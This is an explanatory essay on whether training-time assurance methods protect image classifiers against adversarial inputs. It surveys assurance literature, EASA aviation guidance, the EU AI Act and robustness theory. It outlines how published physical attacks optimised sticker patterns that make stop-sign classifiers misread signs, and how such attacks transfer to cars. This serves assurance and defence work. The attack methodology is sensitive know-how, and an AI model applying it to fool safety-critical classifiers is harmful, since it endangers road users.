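# Do training-time assurance methods also protect image classifiers against adversarial inputs?

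## Assurance, robustness and adversarial inputs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the types of road sign used in one country. Engineers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Where a wrong answer could hurt someone, the engineers must also produce evidence that the program is safe enough for its intended use, which is called assurance. Part of this evidence usually concerns the steps they took during training to make the classifier cope with pictures unlike its training data. Whether those steps also protect it against pictures deliberately altered to cause errors is a separate question, and a safety argument that treats the two as the same may overstate how safe the classifier is.

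Developers of a road-sign classifier for a self-driving car might expect rain, glare and a dirty lens, and so add rainy, overexposed and smeared copies of their pictures to the training data. They may also limit how closely the model fits accidental details, and combine the votes of several models. Even if the classifier then handles bad weather well in tests, someone with a copy of it could work out a pattern of stickers that makes it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, print the pattern and stick it on a stop sign.

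Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier misread it. The classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 100% of pictures taken in the lab and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. To find the pattern, they photographed signs at various distances, angles and light levels, added artificial crops and changes of brightness, and searched for one set of stickers that would work across the whole collection. A mask kept the pattern on the sign and made it look like graffiti. They made the attack dependable with the same technique developers use to make classifiers dependable, random variation in viewing conditions. They did not set out to compare training methods, so the experiment leaves open how a classifier hardened against rain and glare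 would have performed.

An attack that fools a classifier also does not necessarily fool a car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a recognition system and tried them on four commercial car models whose software they could not inspect. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and stand-in model, 28 had no effect. The other two, both against the stop sign on the same car, worked in all three runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the low success rate is probably due to three of the four cars storing a detected sign until they had driven past it, so that an attack had to succeed at every moment of the approach. This does not seem to fully explain their results, though, because the one car without such a memory resisted every attack and the car that failed had one.

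Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples* that safety is a property of a system, not of an algorithm alone. For example, a program that decides on bank credit can be sensitive to attack and still be safe to operate if an employee double-checks its output. A classifier's resistance to attack is therefore one piece of evidence about whether the system that uses it is safe.

### Where training fits into assurance

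Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, surveyed methods that can supply assurance evidence and sorted them by four stages in a model's life. In data management, engineers collect and label data, put it into a consistent form, and add altered or synthetic samples. In model learning, they choose a type of model and a loss function (a measure of how wrong its answers are), then train the model to reduce the loss. In model verification, they test the trained model on new data, which an independent team may hold, and prove mathematically, where possible, that it has certain properties. If the model fails, they return to an earlier stage. In deployment, they put the model into the complete system, monitor and update it, and protect the other components from its occasional wrong output.

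Training-time assurance methods belong to the first two stages because they act on the data or the learning process. Data augmentation adds altered copies of samples, for instance with the sign rotated or the colours shifted. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting noise in its training data. Engineers may penalise large internal weights, ignore randomly chosen neurons at each training step (dropout), or stop training when the error on held-back data starts to rise. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. Transfer learning starts from a model already trained on a related task. Proofs about a finished model, filters on its inputs and monitors in the running system come later, so they are not training-time methods.

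Ensembles are a borderline case between training-time and post-training methods. Ashmore and colleagues place them in model learning, whereas Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, classify them as post-training methods. Model learning is the more suitable category for assurance because the benefit of an ensemble depends on how its members differ, and engineers determine much of that difference in training, for example by giving each member a different subset of the data.

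Most of these methods should deliver robustness. Ashmore and colleagues call a model robust if it performs well when its inputs in operation differ from its training data, and they give flooded roads and failed sensors as examples. Ben Braiek and Khomh offer a tighter definition, under which a model is robust if changes from a specified domain do not push its performance below a permitted tolerance. A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the changes and the tolerance. For example, a developer may have excellent evidence that a model is robust to snow on traffic signs but none that it is robust to stickers.

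### Three domains of input

Ashmore and colleagues also supply a vocabulary for naming the changes. They begin with the input domain, which is everything the software will accept. For a model that takes greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, that comes to 256^65,536 possible pictures, nearly all of them meaningless static. Inside it they mark out smaller domains:

- The operational domain holds the inputs to expect in the intended use, including the effects of the environment. A picture taken with a fly on the lens belongs here.
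- The failure domain holds the inputs that may arrive when some other part of the system has broken, such as a picture taken through a cracked lens.
- The adversarial domain holds the inputs that may arrive when someone attacks the system. A sign image whose pixels an attacker has adjusted to cause an error is the standard example.

Engineers can partly cover the first two domains by collecting images while driving in the rain and by reviewing the system's design for faults that would spoil an image. Some of those faults never affect the model, because a system can withhold images from a camera that has failed its built-in test. For the adversarial domain, Ashmore and colleagues recommend checking the model against known attack methods and malformed inputs. They concede that this leaves out unknown attack methods, and they list measuring coverage in this domain as an open challenge.

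The definitions allow the domains to overlap. A splash of mud could in principle land in exactly the pattern an attacker would have chosen. The cases differ in how the image is produced, because an attacker looks for the classifier's mistakes and mud lands without regard to them.

### What an attacker knows, changes and wants

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make the model err, usually so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly. Serban and colleagues formalize this as finding the smallest change δ to a correctly classified image x such that the classifier f gives x + δ a different label and every pixel stays within its valid range. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

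How worrying an attack is depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal weights and any defences. With black-box access, the attacker knows none of this and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Serban and colleagues call partial knowledge grey-box. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, has separate parts on white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another. The two road-sign studies assumed different levels of access. Eykholt and colleagues assumed white-box access, reasoning in part that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle's software. Wang and colleagues built their attacks on publicly available models and then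 transferred them to the cars.

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change with a norm, which turns a list of pixel changes into one number. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. In the same greyscale image, with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting all 65,536 pixels by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 2.56. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms, so it is the smaller change in ℓ2 but 100 times larger in ℓ∞. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the stated norm, so its value is meaningful only when the norm is given.

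Stickers fit this scheme badly because they change a small patch of the sign a great deal and would exceed any small ℓ∞ budget. Serban and colleagues doubt that small changes deserve so much attention in security, since often no person is watching the input, and covering or removing a stop sign may be easier than computing an attack on it. They accept that small changes matter for robustness more broadly, because slight wear in a sensor should not change the output much. A small budget is also useful in experiments because it keeps the true label beyond dispute, so if the model changes its answer on an image it had classified correctly, the new answer is an error.

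A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a classifier gets 95 of 100 test images right, and an attack then causes it to misclassify 60 of those 95, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 35%.

### Average case and worst case

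Engineers who test a classifier with random noise and engineers who test it with attacks are estimating different quantities. Write D for the distribution from which images x and labels y come, r for a distribution of random changes, and 1{…} for a count that is 1 when the classifier errs and 0 when it does not. Then the two errors are:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]}_{\text{average-case error under random change}}\qquad\quad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]}_{\text{worst-case error within the budget}}$$

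Both formulas average over images. Inside the brackets, the left-hand formula also averages over changes to each image, while the right-hand one takes the most damaging change.

Weather and sensor noise belong to the average case on the left. Accuracy under such changes is called corruption robustness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a widely known test of it, with 15 types of corruption, including fog, snow, frost, motion blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Fog is not a small number added to each pixel, so the paper replaces x + δ with a general corruption function c(x), but the averaging is the same. For contrast, the paper also gives a worst-case formula in which the same change must apply to every image. The worst-case formula above follows *Towards Deep Learning Models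 Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and lets the attacker choose a different change for each image, which makes the attacker stronger.

The average-case and worst-case errors can differ greatly on a single image. If one in a million of the changes within the budget makes the classifier err on that image, and random changes fall evenly over the budget, the image adds 0.000001 to the average-case sum and 1 to the worst-case sum. A tester who tries a thousand random changes has about one chance in a thousand of finding an error. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) relates the two errors through the probability that the label stays the same under noise. The paper sets out to compute that probability, whereas adversarial robustness depends only on whether it is less than one.

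If the random changes all stay within the budget, the average-case error cannot exceed the worst-case error, so a low worst-case error guarantees a low average-case error. But a classifier with a low average-case error can still have a high worst-case error. A low worst-case error also doesn't guarantee good results in fog, which alters a picture far more than a small budget allows.

The same contrast applies to training. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) describes a standard form of data augmentation, which it traces back to 1992, as minimising the expected loss over random changes to the input. This is the left-hand formula with a smooth loss in place of the error count. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the same formula and adds, in passing and without a figure for the shortfall, that the many algorithms of this type fail to produce classifiers robust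 enough to challenging perturbations. Dropout, ensembles and transfer learning do not follow this formula, so the remark does not show whether they protect against adversarial inputs.

Adversarial training goes after the right-hand formula directly. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two layers, in which θ stands for the model's weights and L for the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

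The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the altered images. In practice, the procedure shifts a training image's pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims the total change back to the budget and repeats this several times. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, and makes new attacks as the weights change. With an ℓ∞ budget, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy in 2017 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and over 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against the strongest attacks they tried. The networks needed much more capacity than ordinary classification requires. Ashmore and colleagues count adding adversarial examples to the training data as a kind of augmentation, but the protection it gives is intended. Adversarial training is therefore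 the baseline for judging incidental robustness, which is resistance to attack that comes from a method not designed to provide it. A gain from dropout or from rainy training pictures is hard to judge until someone compares it with adversarial training on the same images, under the same attack and budget.

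## What assurance surveys, guidance and law say

People who say that training-time assurance methods protect against attack may mean any of three things, which need very different amounts of evidence:

- The weak claim is that some of these methods help a little against some attacks. One fair experiment could establish it. Suppose a classifier trained with dropout has a robust accuracy of 12% under some attack, and the same classifier trained without dropout has 8%. That would be enough, provided the difference is larger than the usual variation between training runs.
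- The middle claim is that the methods can earn partial credit in a security argument, so that a developer who has used them may do less of something else. For this, the gain has to hold up against an attacker who knows which method the developer used. The developer also has to know how large the gain is, because nobody can reduce the remaining work by an unknown amount.
- The strong claim is that the methods can replace work aimed at attack. The classifier would then have to resist the attacks in its threat model about as well as one that developers had hardened on purpose, for example with adversarial training.

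These claims are easy to confuse in a safety argument. A developer could write "we trained the classifier with dropout, which improves robustness", cite a respectable source, and mean only the weak claim. A reviewer might think the sentence also covers adversarial inputs, such as stickers on stop signs.

### Robustness in the Ashmore survey

Ashmore and colleagues say that a trained model should perform well on suitable measures and be robust, reusable and interpretable. They define robustness in terms of variation in the environment and in the system, and neither category includes an attacker.

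They then match methods to mostly specific benefits. Changing the geometry of training images may make a model robust to the position and orientation of objects, and changing their brightness and colour may help with differences in lighting. Dropout makes the model less reliant on any single neuron, and erasing random parts of the training images makes it less reliant on any single part of a picture.

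Random erasing looks like the most promising of these against the road-sign attack, since a sticker also hides part of a sign, but Ashmore and colleagues do not claim that it protects against such attacks. Erasing a patch only removes information, whereas Eykholt and colleagues searched for a pattern of stickers that would push the classifier towards a particular wrong answer. A classifier could learn to recognise a sign with any one patch missing and still react strongly to a sticker placed there.

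Ashmore and colleagues come closer to a claim about attack when they compare augmentation with regularisation. They point out that augmentation requires engineers to identify all the ways in which inputs could deviate from the training data, while regularisation can improve robustness without this knowledge. In the same sentence, they call it an open challenge to understand robustness in a way that is meaningful for the context of use. Not needing a list of deviations would be a real advantage against an attacker, whose moves nobody can list in advance, but they do not conclude that regularisation is the right defence. Nor would that follow, because a method that needs no list may still fail to cover the deviations that matter. For example, a penalty on large weights discourages complicated models in general, but may do very little about the few changes to an image that an attacker would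 pick.

They call robustness to adversarial perturbations problematic for deep neural networks, even when the networks are robust to random noise. This does not contradict the weak claim, since a model can fail under attack and still do slightly better than it would have without training on noise.

The survey's summary table lacks this caution. It has a single column for "robust" and marks ensembles, hyperparameter tuning, batch normalisation, simpler models, augmentation, regularisation and early stopping as supporting it, even though the text discusses ensembles only as a way to improve performance. Transfer learning is not marked as supporting robustness. Ashmore and colleagues say it makes models reusable, but warn that it can carry failures and faults from the old model into the new one. Someone who read only the table and took "robust" to include resistance to attack would conclude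 that the marked methods help protect against attack, which the text does not claim.

Most of the measures that Ashmore and colleagues recommend against attack are designed specifically for that purpose. Besides adding adversarial examples to the training data, they describe two kinds of mathematical proof for the verification stage. One uses a solver to show that the model gives the same answer everywhere in a region around a given input. The other, a method called AI², calculates an overestimate of the outputs that a network could give for such a region, and the guarantee holds if that overestimate contains only the right answer. They add that engineers can learn little from a region around an input about which real-world changes the system can tolerate, so a proof of this kind might not cover stickers either.

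### The sentence about batch normalisation

In one sentence of their survey, Ashmore and colleagues seem to credit an ordinary training method with protection against attack. They describe "a batch normalization method" by Ross and Doshi-Velez that discourages sensitivity to parameters and so makes a model harder to fool with adversarial examples. Batch normalisation is a standard technique for making deep networks easier to train, and engineers use it without attackers in mind. If it also made models harder to attack, it would be a good example of incidental robustness.

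The sentence is probably a mistake. Ross and Doshi-Velez called their paper *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing Their Input Gradients*, and a penalty on input gradients is a different technique from batch normalisation. In simplified form, batch normalisation is on the left and a gradient penalty on the right:

$$\hat{h}=\frac{h-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}\qquad\qquad\qquad L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big\|_2^2$$

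On the left, h is one of the network's internal values for an image. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of that value over the current batch of training images, μ_B, and divides by its standard deviation, σ_B. On the right, the training procedure minimises the usual loss L plus a penalty weighted by λ. The penalty is large when small changes to the pixels of x would change the loss quickly. Minimising it makes the loss flatter around each training image, which should make it harder for an attacker to raise the loss by changing pixels. The penalty concerns sensitivity to the input, whereas Ashmore and colleagues discuss sensitivity to parameters, the numbers the model learns in training.

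Their next sentence, by contrast, fits batch normalisation but not a gradient penalty. They write that the method adds noise to the network's hidden units during training, can have a regularising effect and sometimes makes dropout unnecessary. Batch normalisation adds noise because μ_B and σ_B depend on which other images are in the batch, whereas a gradient penalty adds none. Ashmore and colleagues most likely mixed up descriptions of two methods. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe batch normalisation as a way to reduce the computation needed for training, and cite a different work for it.

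This correction leaves the survey with no example of an ordinary training method that protects against adversarial examples, so only its general remark about regularisation supports even the weak claim. The title of Ross and Doshi-Velez's paper gives improving resistance to attack as one of two aims, so any protection from their penalty is intended. A safety argument that cited the survey as evidence that batch normalisation protects against attack would be relying on a paper about something else. Experiments are needed to show how the two techniques perform under attack.

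### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper contains objectives that EASA expects applicants to meet when they seek approval for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and not yet as definitive guidance. Many of the objectives belong to learning assurance, EASA's name for the planned actions that show that a learning process gave an adequate model. Three others concern information security:

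- Under IS-01, the applicant identifies security risks that affect safety, including threats that come from the use of machine learning. EASA suggests considering evasion attacks (which use adversarial examples), poisoning attacks (changes to data that alter the model's behaviour) and oracle attacks (sending chosen inputs to a model and studying its outputs, often to prepare a more harmful attack).
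- Under IS-02, the applicant documents an approach to reducing these risks.
- Under IS-03, the applicant shows that the security controls it has introduced are effective.

EASA's comment on IS-02 comes closest to the middle claim. In it, EASA refers applicants to a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that lists security controls specific to machine learning. EASA says some of these controls "appear to be in line with" some of the learning assurance objectives. If a control and an objective require the same work, an applicant could reasonably do it once and count it toward both, which would be partial credit.

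However, the remark supports augmentation and dropout less than it may seem to. EASA does not name the matching controls and objectives, or say how much credit a match should earn. The match may also have nothing to do with incidental robustness, because learning assurance includes some work aimed at attacks. Under objective LM-13, the applicant verifies that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. EASA suggests testing it with snow and fog, with inputs from outside the distribution that the model should handle, and with adversarial cases. It proposes finding the adversarial cases with optimisation tools that imitate an adversary searching for a damaging input. The applicant could then add these inputs to the data and retrain the model. A security control that required adversarial examples in training would closely match this objective, but a developer who had only added rain to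 the training images would get no credit under that control.

LM-13 covers both weather and attacks, but adversarial cases are a separate set of tests, so good results in snow and fog are no reason to skip them. EASA defines adversarial cases broadly, as cases that do not come from the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour, so they need not involve an attacker. Ordinary input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, fall under a different objective, LM-12, on the stability of the trained model.

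EASA does not seem to rely on regularisation for security. It describes regularisation as a typical way to avoid overfitting, especially when data are scarce, and adds that applicants may not need it when they have far more data than the model has parameters. This advice makes sense if the purpose is to avoid overfitting, but having plenty of data would not be a sufficient reason to omit regularisation if it were also part of the defence against attack.

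A similar point applies to combining several models. EASA warns applicants who duplicate a function in independent items to confirm that this brings the expected improvement, for example by checking that the items' errors are uncorrelated. The warning is about reliability, but it matters even more under attack, since an attack built on one model often works on another. Two classifiers that rarely fail on the same foggy picture might both fail on a picture altered to fool one of them.

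EASA addresses the strong claim most clearly. It states that no commonly recognised protection measures have proved effective in all cases, and that the initial protection of a machine-learning application may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to be able to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks. Since EASA doesn't trust dedicated security measures to work in every case, it is unlikely to accept weather augmentation in their place.

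### A complaint about aviation standards

*Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) came out a month before EASA published Issue 02. In it, a cybersecurity subcommittee of the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body, objected that standards under development covered unintentional errors but not intentional errors and attacks. It addressed the objection to two committees, SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, and asked them to include protection against attack in the first issue of their standard.

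The subcommittee argues against a version of the strong claim. It says that even a nearly defect-free implementation of a model is not sufficient, because safety risks also come from the training data and the development environment, and someone may tamper with either. A developer can follow every instruction for augmentation and regularisation correctly and still train on data that an attacker has altered.

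The subcommittee also describes two separate scales that aviation uses for conventional software. Design Assurance Levels set the rigour of development according to how bad a failure would be, and Security Assurance Levels do the same for threats. The subcommittee wants similar levels for the aspects unique to machine learning, and it would broaden learning assurance to include safeguarding the training data. This would add security work for developers rather than give existing learning assurance credit for security.

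The complaint is limited evidence about adversarial examples. The subcommittee says current guidance fails to address four threats: data poisoning, the introduction of bias, the extraction of a model for reverse engineering, and conditions that stop a system from calling its model at all. The list doesn't include altered images that make a classifier err, although the general complaint about attacks would cover them. The working group's members also came from Honeywell, Northrop Grumman and GE Aerospace, which need approval for their products, and the paper argues that missing guidance could delay deployment. The members therefore have an interest in having a standard to comply with, but that gives them little reason to invent a gap in the guidance.

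Any answer to the complaint would have to appear in the two committees' standard, ED-324/ARP6983. An adequate answer would include objectives that a developer could meet only by considering an attacker. The complaint is evidence about the committees' work in February 2024, so a safety argument should not cite it as a description of the finished standard.

### Robustness and cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

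Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. For instance, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes robustness research as an effort to mitigate undesired changes in a model's outputs, which can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes. Either kind of cause can affect the model, its inputs or its training data.

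The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, uses "robustness" more narrowly and places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 treats robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. Paragraph 5 treats cybersecurity as resilience to unauthorised third parties who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and covers both adversarial examples and data poisoning.

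For an image classifier covered by the article, evidence about fog would therefore belong under robustness, and evidence about adversarial stickers would belong under cybersecurity. Researchers use "robustness" for both, so a developer who cites a paper for the "robustness" of a training method has to check which one the researchers tested.

Article 15 does not forbid a developer from using the same method for both purposes. A provider could present dropout as a measure against adversarial examples, but would need evidence that it works against them. The article is therefore compatible with the weak claim and, if the evidence is good enough, with the middle one. It does not support the idea that tests in bad weather alone satisfy the cybersecurity duty.

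European standards bodies are writing standards that would let developers check whether they meet these duties. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard on cybersecurity that covers measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) and adversarial examples. The draft also includes objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves a given goal related to a vulnerability. Under such criteria, augmentation could count as adequate only if it met the goal, even if it is good practice. Model poisoning is relevant to transfer learning, which starts from a pre-trained component. The draft therefore implies that a method developers use to make a model more dependable could also be a route for an attack.

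The titles of two other standards show the same division. ISO/IEC 24029 covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ETSI EN 304 223 covers baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. An engineer who searched only for "robustness" could miss the requirements about attackers.

### From concept paper to aviation rules

EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft open to public comment that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents them as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. That section contains Article 15, so the article's separate duties on robustness and cybersecurity should carry over into aviation.

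The notice mainly changes the requirements' status and reach. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes it as a new framework for all aviation sectors and says a second notice will connect it to existing aviation regulations. EASA would classify AI systems by their level of authority and adjust the assurance requirements to each system's effect on safety. Grading by authority and safety impact determines how much evidence a system needs, but it cannot settle whether evidence of robustness to weather may substitute for evidence of robustness to attack.

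EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. None of these additions addresses whether training methods should get credit for security, but the extension to advanced automation makes that question more pressing. When nobody checks a classifier's output, the system's safety depends more on the classifier's own resistance to attack and on the other automatic safeguards.

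In a more recent summary of its approach, written for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that a regulator might ask an applicant. It puts the question about whether a model is robust under AI assurance, and the one about cyber threats under operational monitoring, with changes in the data, misuse and incidents after deployment. It is sensible to ask there how an operator would notice an attack, but a regulator who asked about attacks only there would learn little about whether the classifier could resist one, because its training is over by then.

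The same paper describes MLEAP, a research project that EASA expected to help refine objectives such as LM-13. The project addressed generalisation to new data, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of algorithms and models. Any results on adversarial examples would come under robustness. A developer citing them would again have to check which changes to the input the researchers had tried.

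### What the claims rest on

Ashmore and colleagues surveyed the work of others, so each of their claims is only as good as the work they cite for it. When they write that dropout increases robustness, "robustness" can mean only what the cited researchers measured. If those researchers counted errors on new but unaltered images, the claim has no bearing on adversarial inputs. EASA based its remark about matching controls and objectives on a comparison with ENISA's list, not on measurements of how well a model resists attack. Article 15 imposes a duty whether or not any known method can fulfil it.

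A developer can use these documents to establish who claims what. Ashmore and colleagues give some general support to the weak claim, though their one specific example is probably an error. EASA allows for the middle claim but does not name a method that would earn the credit. Ashmore and colleagues, EASA and the Aerospace Industries Association do not make the strong claim, and Article 15 does not contain it. Testing even the weak claim requires training classifiers with and without these methods and attacking them.

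## What theory predicts

A short calculation shows how a classifier can withstand noise and still fail under an attack of the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score, f(x) = w·x + b. It picks one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Suppose that all the weights have the same size, though not all the same sign, and that ‖w‖₂ = 1. Each weight is then about 0.018 or −0.018.

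Now shift every pixel value up or down by ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. If a coin toss decides each direction, most of the shifts cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights picks every direction so that the score falls, and nothing cancels:

$$\underbrace{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2\approx 0.03}_{\text{random signs, one standard deviation}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1=\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74}_{\text{worst choice of signs}}$$

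Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, about 55.4. Under random signs, an image with a score of 0.5 is about 16 standard deviations from an error, so noise will practically never change its class. The attack lowers the same score to −1.24. The random pattern and the attacker's pattern have the same size in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm, so their effects differ only because of their directions.

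The attacker needs less than the full budget. Shifting each pixel value by 0.009 lowers the score from 0.5 to zero, the decision boundary where the classifier's answer changes. The 0.009 shift is the image's margin in the ℓ∞ norm, which for a linear classifier equals |f(x)|/‖w‖₁.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, cannot protect a linear classifier by shrinking all the weights and the constant b by the same factor. If training halves them, the score falls to 0.25 and ‖w‖₁ falls to 27.7, so the margin is still 0.009. To increase the margin, weight decay has to change the weights relative to one another. For example, if only 100 weights were nonzero and ‖w‖₂ were still 1, ‖w‖₁ would be at most 10, and a score of 0.5 would survive the attack. Whether a classifier could reach that score with so few pixel values depends on the pictures.

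### From linear classifiers to neural networks

The decision boundary of a neural network is curved, but it may be almost flat near an image. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how flat it must be for random noise to still need a much larger change than an attack to reach the boundary. They compared the shortest distance from an image to the boundary with the distance in a random direction. For a linear classifier with d input values, the distance in a random direction is typically longer by a factor of about √d. This factor is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 400 for the networks they tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many classes.

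They also considered an attacker who can search only among combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The factor then falls to √(d/m). If m is 1% of the d dimensions, this attacker needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one, which might still be too small to see. In one demonstration, they allowed only combinations of scaled and shifted copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and still found an imperceptible change that fooled a network.

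The result holds for a curved boundary if the boundary bends gently enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure a bend by the radius of the largest ball that fits against it, which must be at least about 5d/m times the distance from the image to the boundary. This condition is demanding for a single random direction, since on a CIFAR-10 image the radius would have to be more than 15,000 times the distance.

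Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images for each. On average, the measured distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one for attackers who could use between a hundredth and all of the dimensions. Their estimates of curvature from two-dimensional slices met the condition for a thousandth of the dimensions. The evidence is therefore good for partly random changes but less direct for purely random ones. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to other kinds of noise and reported that its bounds accurately predicted the behaviour of modern image classifiers.

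An image with thousands of values can be very close to the decision boundary and still keep its classification under a lot of random change. This is reassuring about sensor noise, but it also means that withstanding random change is only weak evidence that a classifier will withstand attacks.

### What errors in noise imply about nearby errors

Noise tests do carry some information about attacks, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a formula for it. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of one image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters, and this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when that number exceeds the distance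 to the boundary. The ℓ2 distance to the nearest error is therefore

$$\text{distance}=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of σ√3072, or about 5.5, so a classifier that survives 99% of changes of that length fails under a chosen change less than a twentieth as long.

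The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. For σ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.50 |

Cutting the error rate in noise tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, would move the nearest error only a third farther away. The last row shows the linear classifier from the start of this section, where the image's score of 0.5 is also its ℓ2 distance to the boundary. To be 95% confident that the error rate is as low as in that row, a tester would have to try about 10 million noisy copies of the image without seeing an error.

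Ford and colleagues compared the formula with real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues use inside adversarial training, to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. An adversarially trained network departed from it most, and the nearest errors it made were farther from the original images than its error rate in noise implied. Training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to attack, though less than adversarial training did.

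One of their ImageNet examples shows a limit of the method. The rate at which noise leads to one wrong class is a poor guide to how close the other wrong classes are. With noise at σ = 0.08, the network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture for a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

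They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It implies that if a classifier gets a share μ < ½ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of those copies lie within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error. No training method can avoid this bound without lowering the error rate in noise. The bound applies to the noisy copies, though, and the clean image could be farther from an error.

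Ford and colleagues conclude that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two manifestations of the same phenomenon. This seems right about the geometry of nearly flat boundaries, but a safety argument needs more than that, and training on noise did not bring the error rate in noise close to three in ten million. In noise with σ = 0.15, one CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.9% of its training images but only 77.5% of test images.

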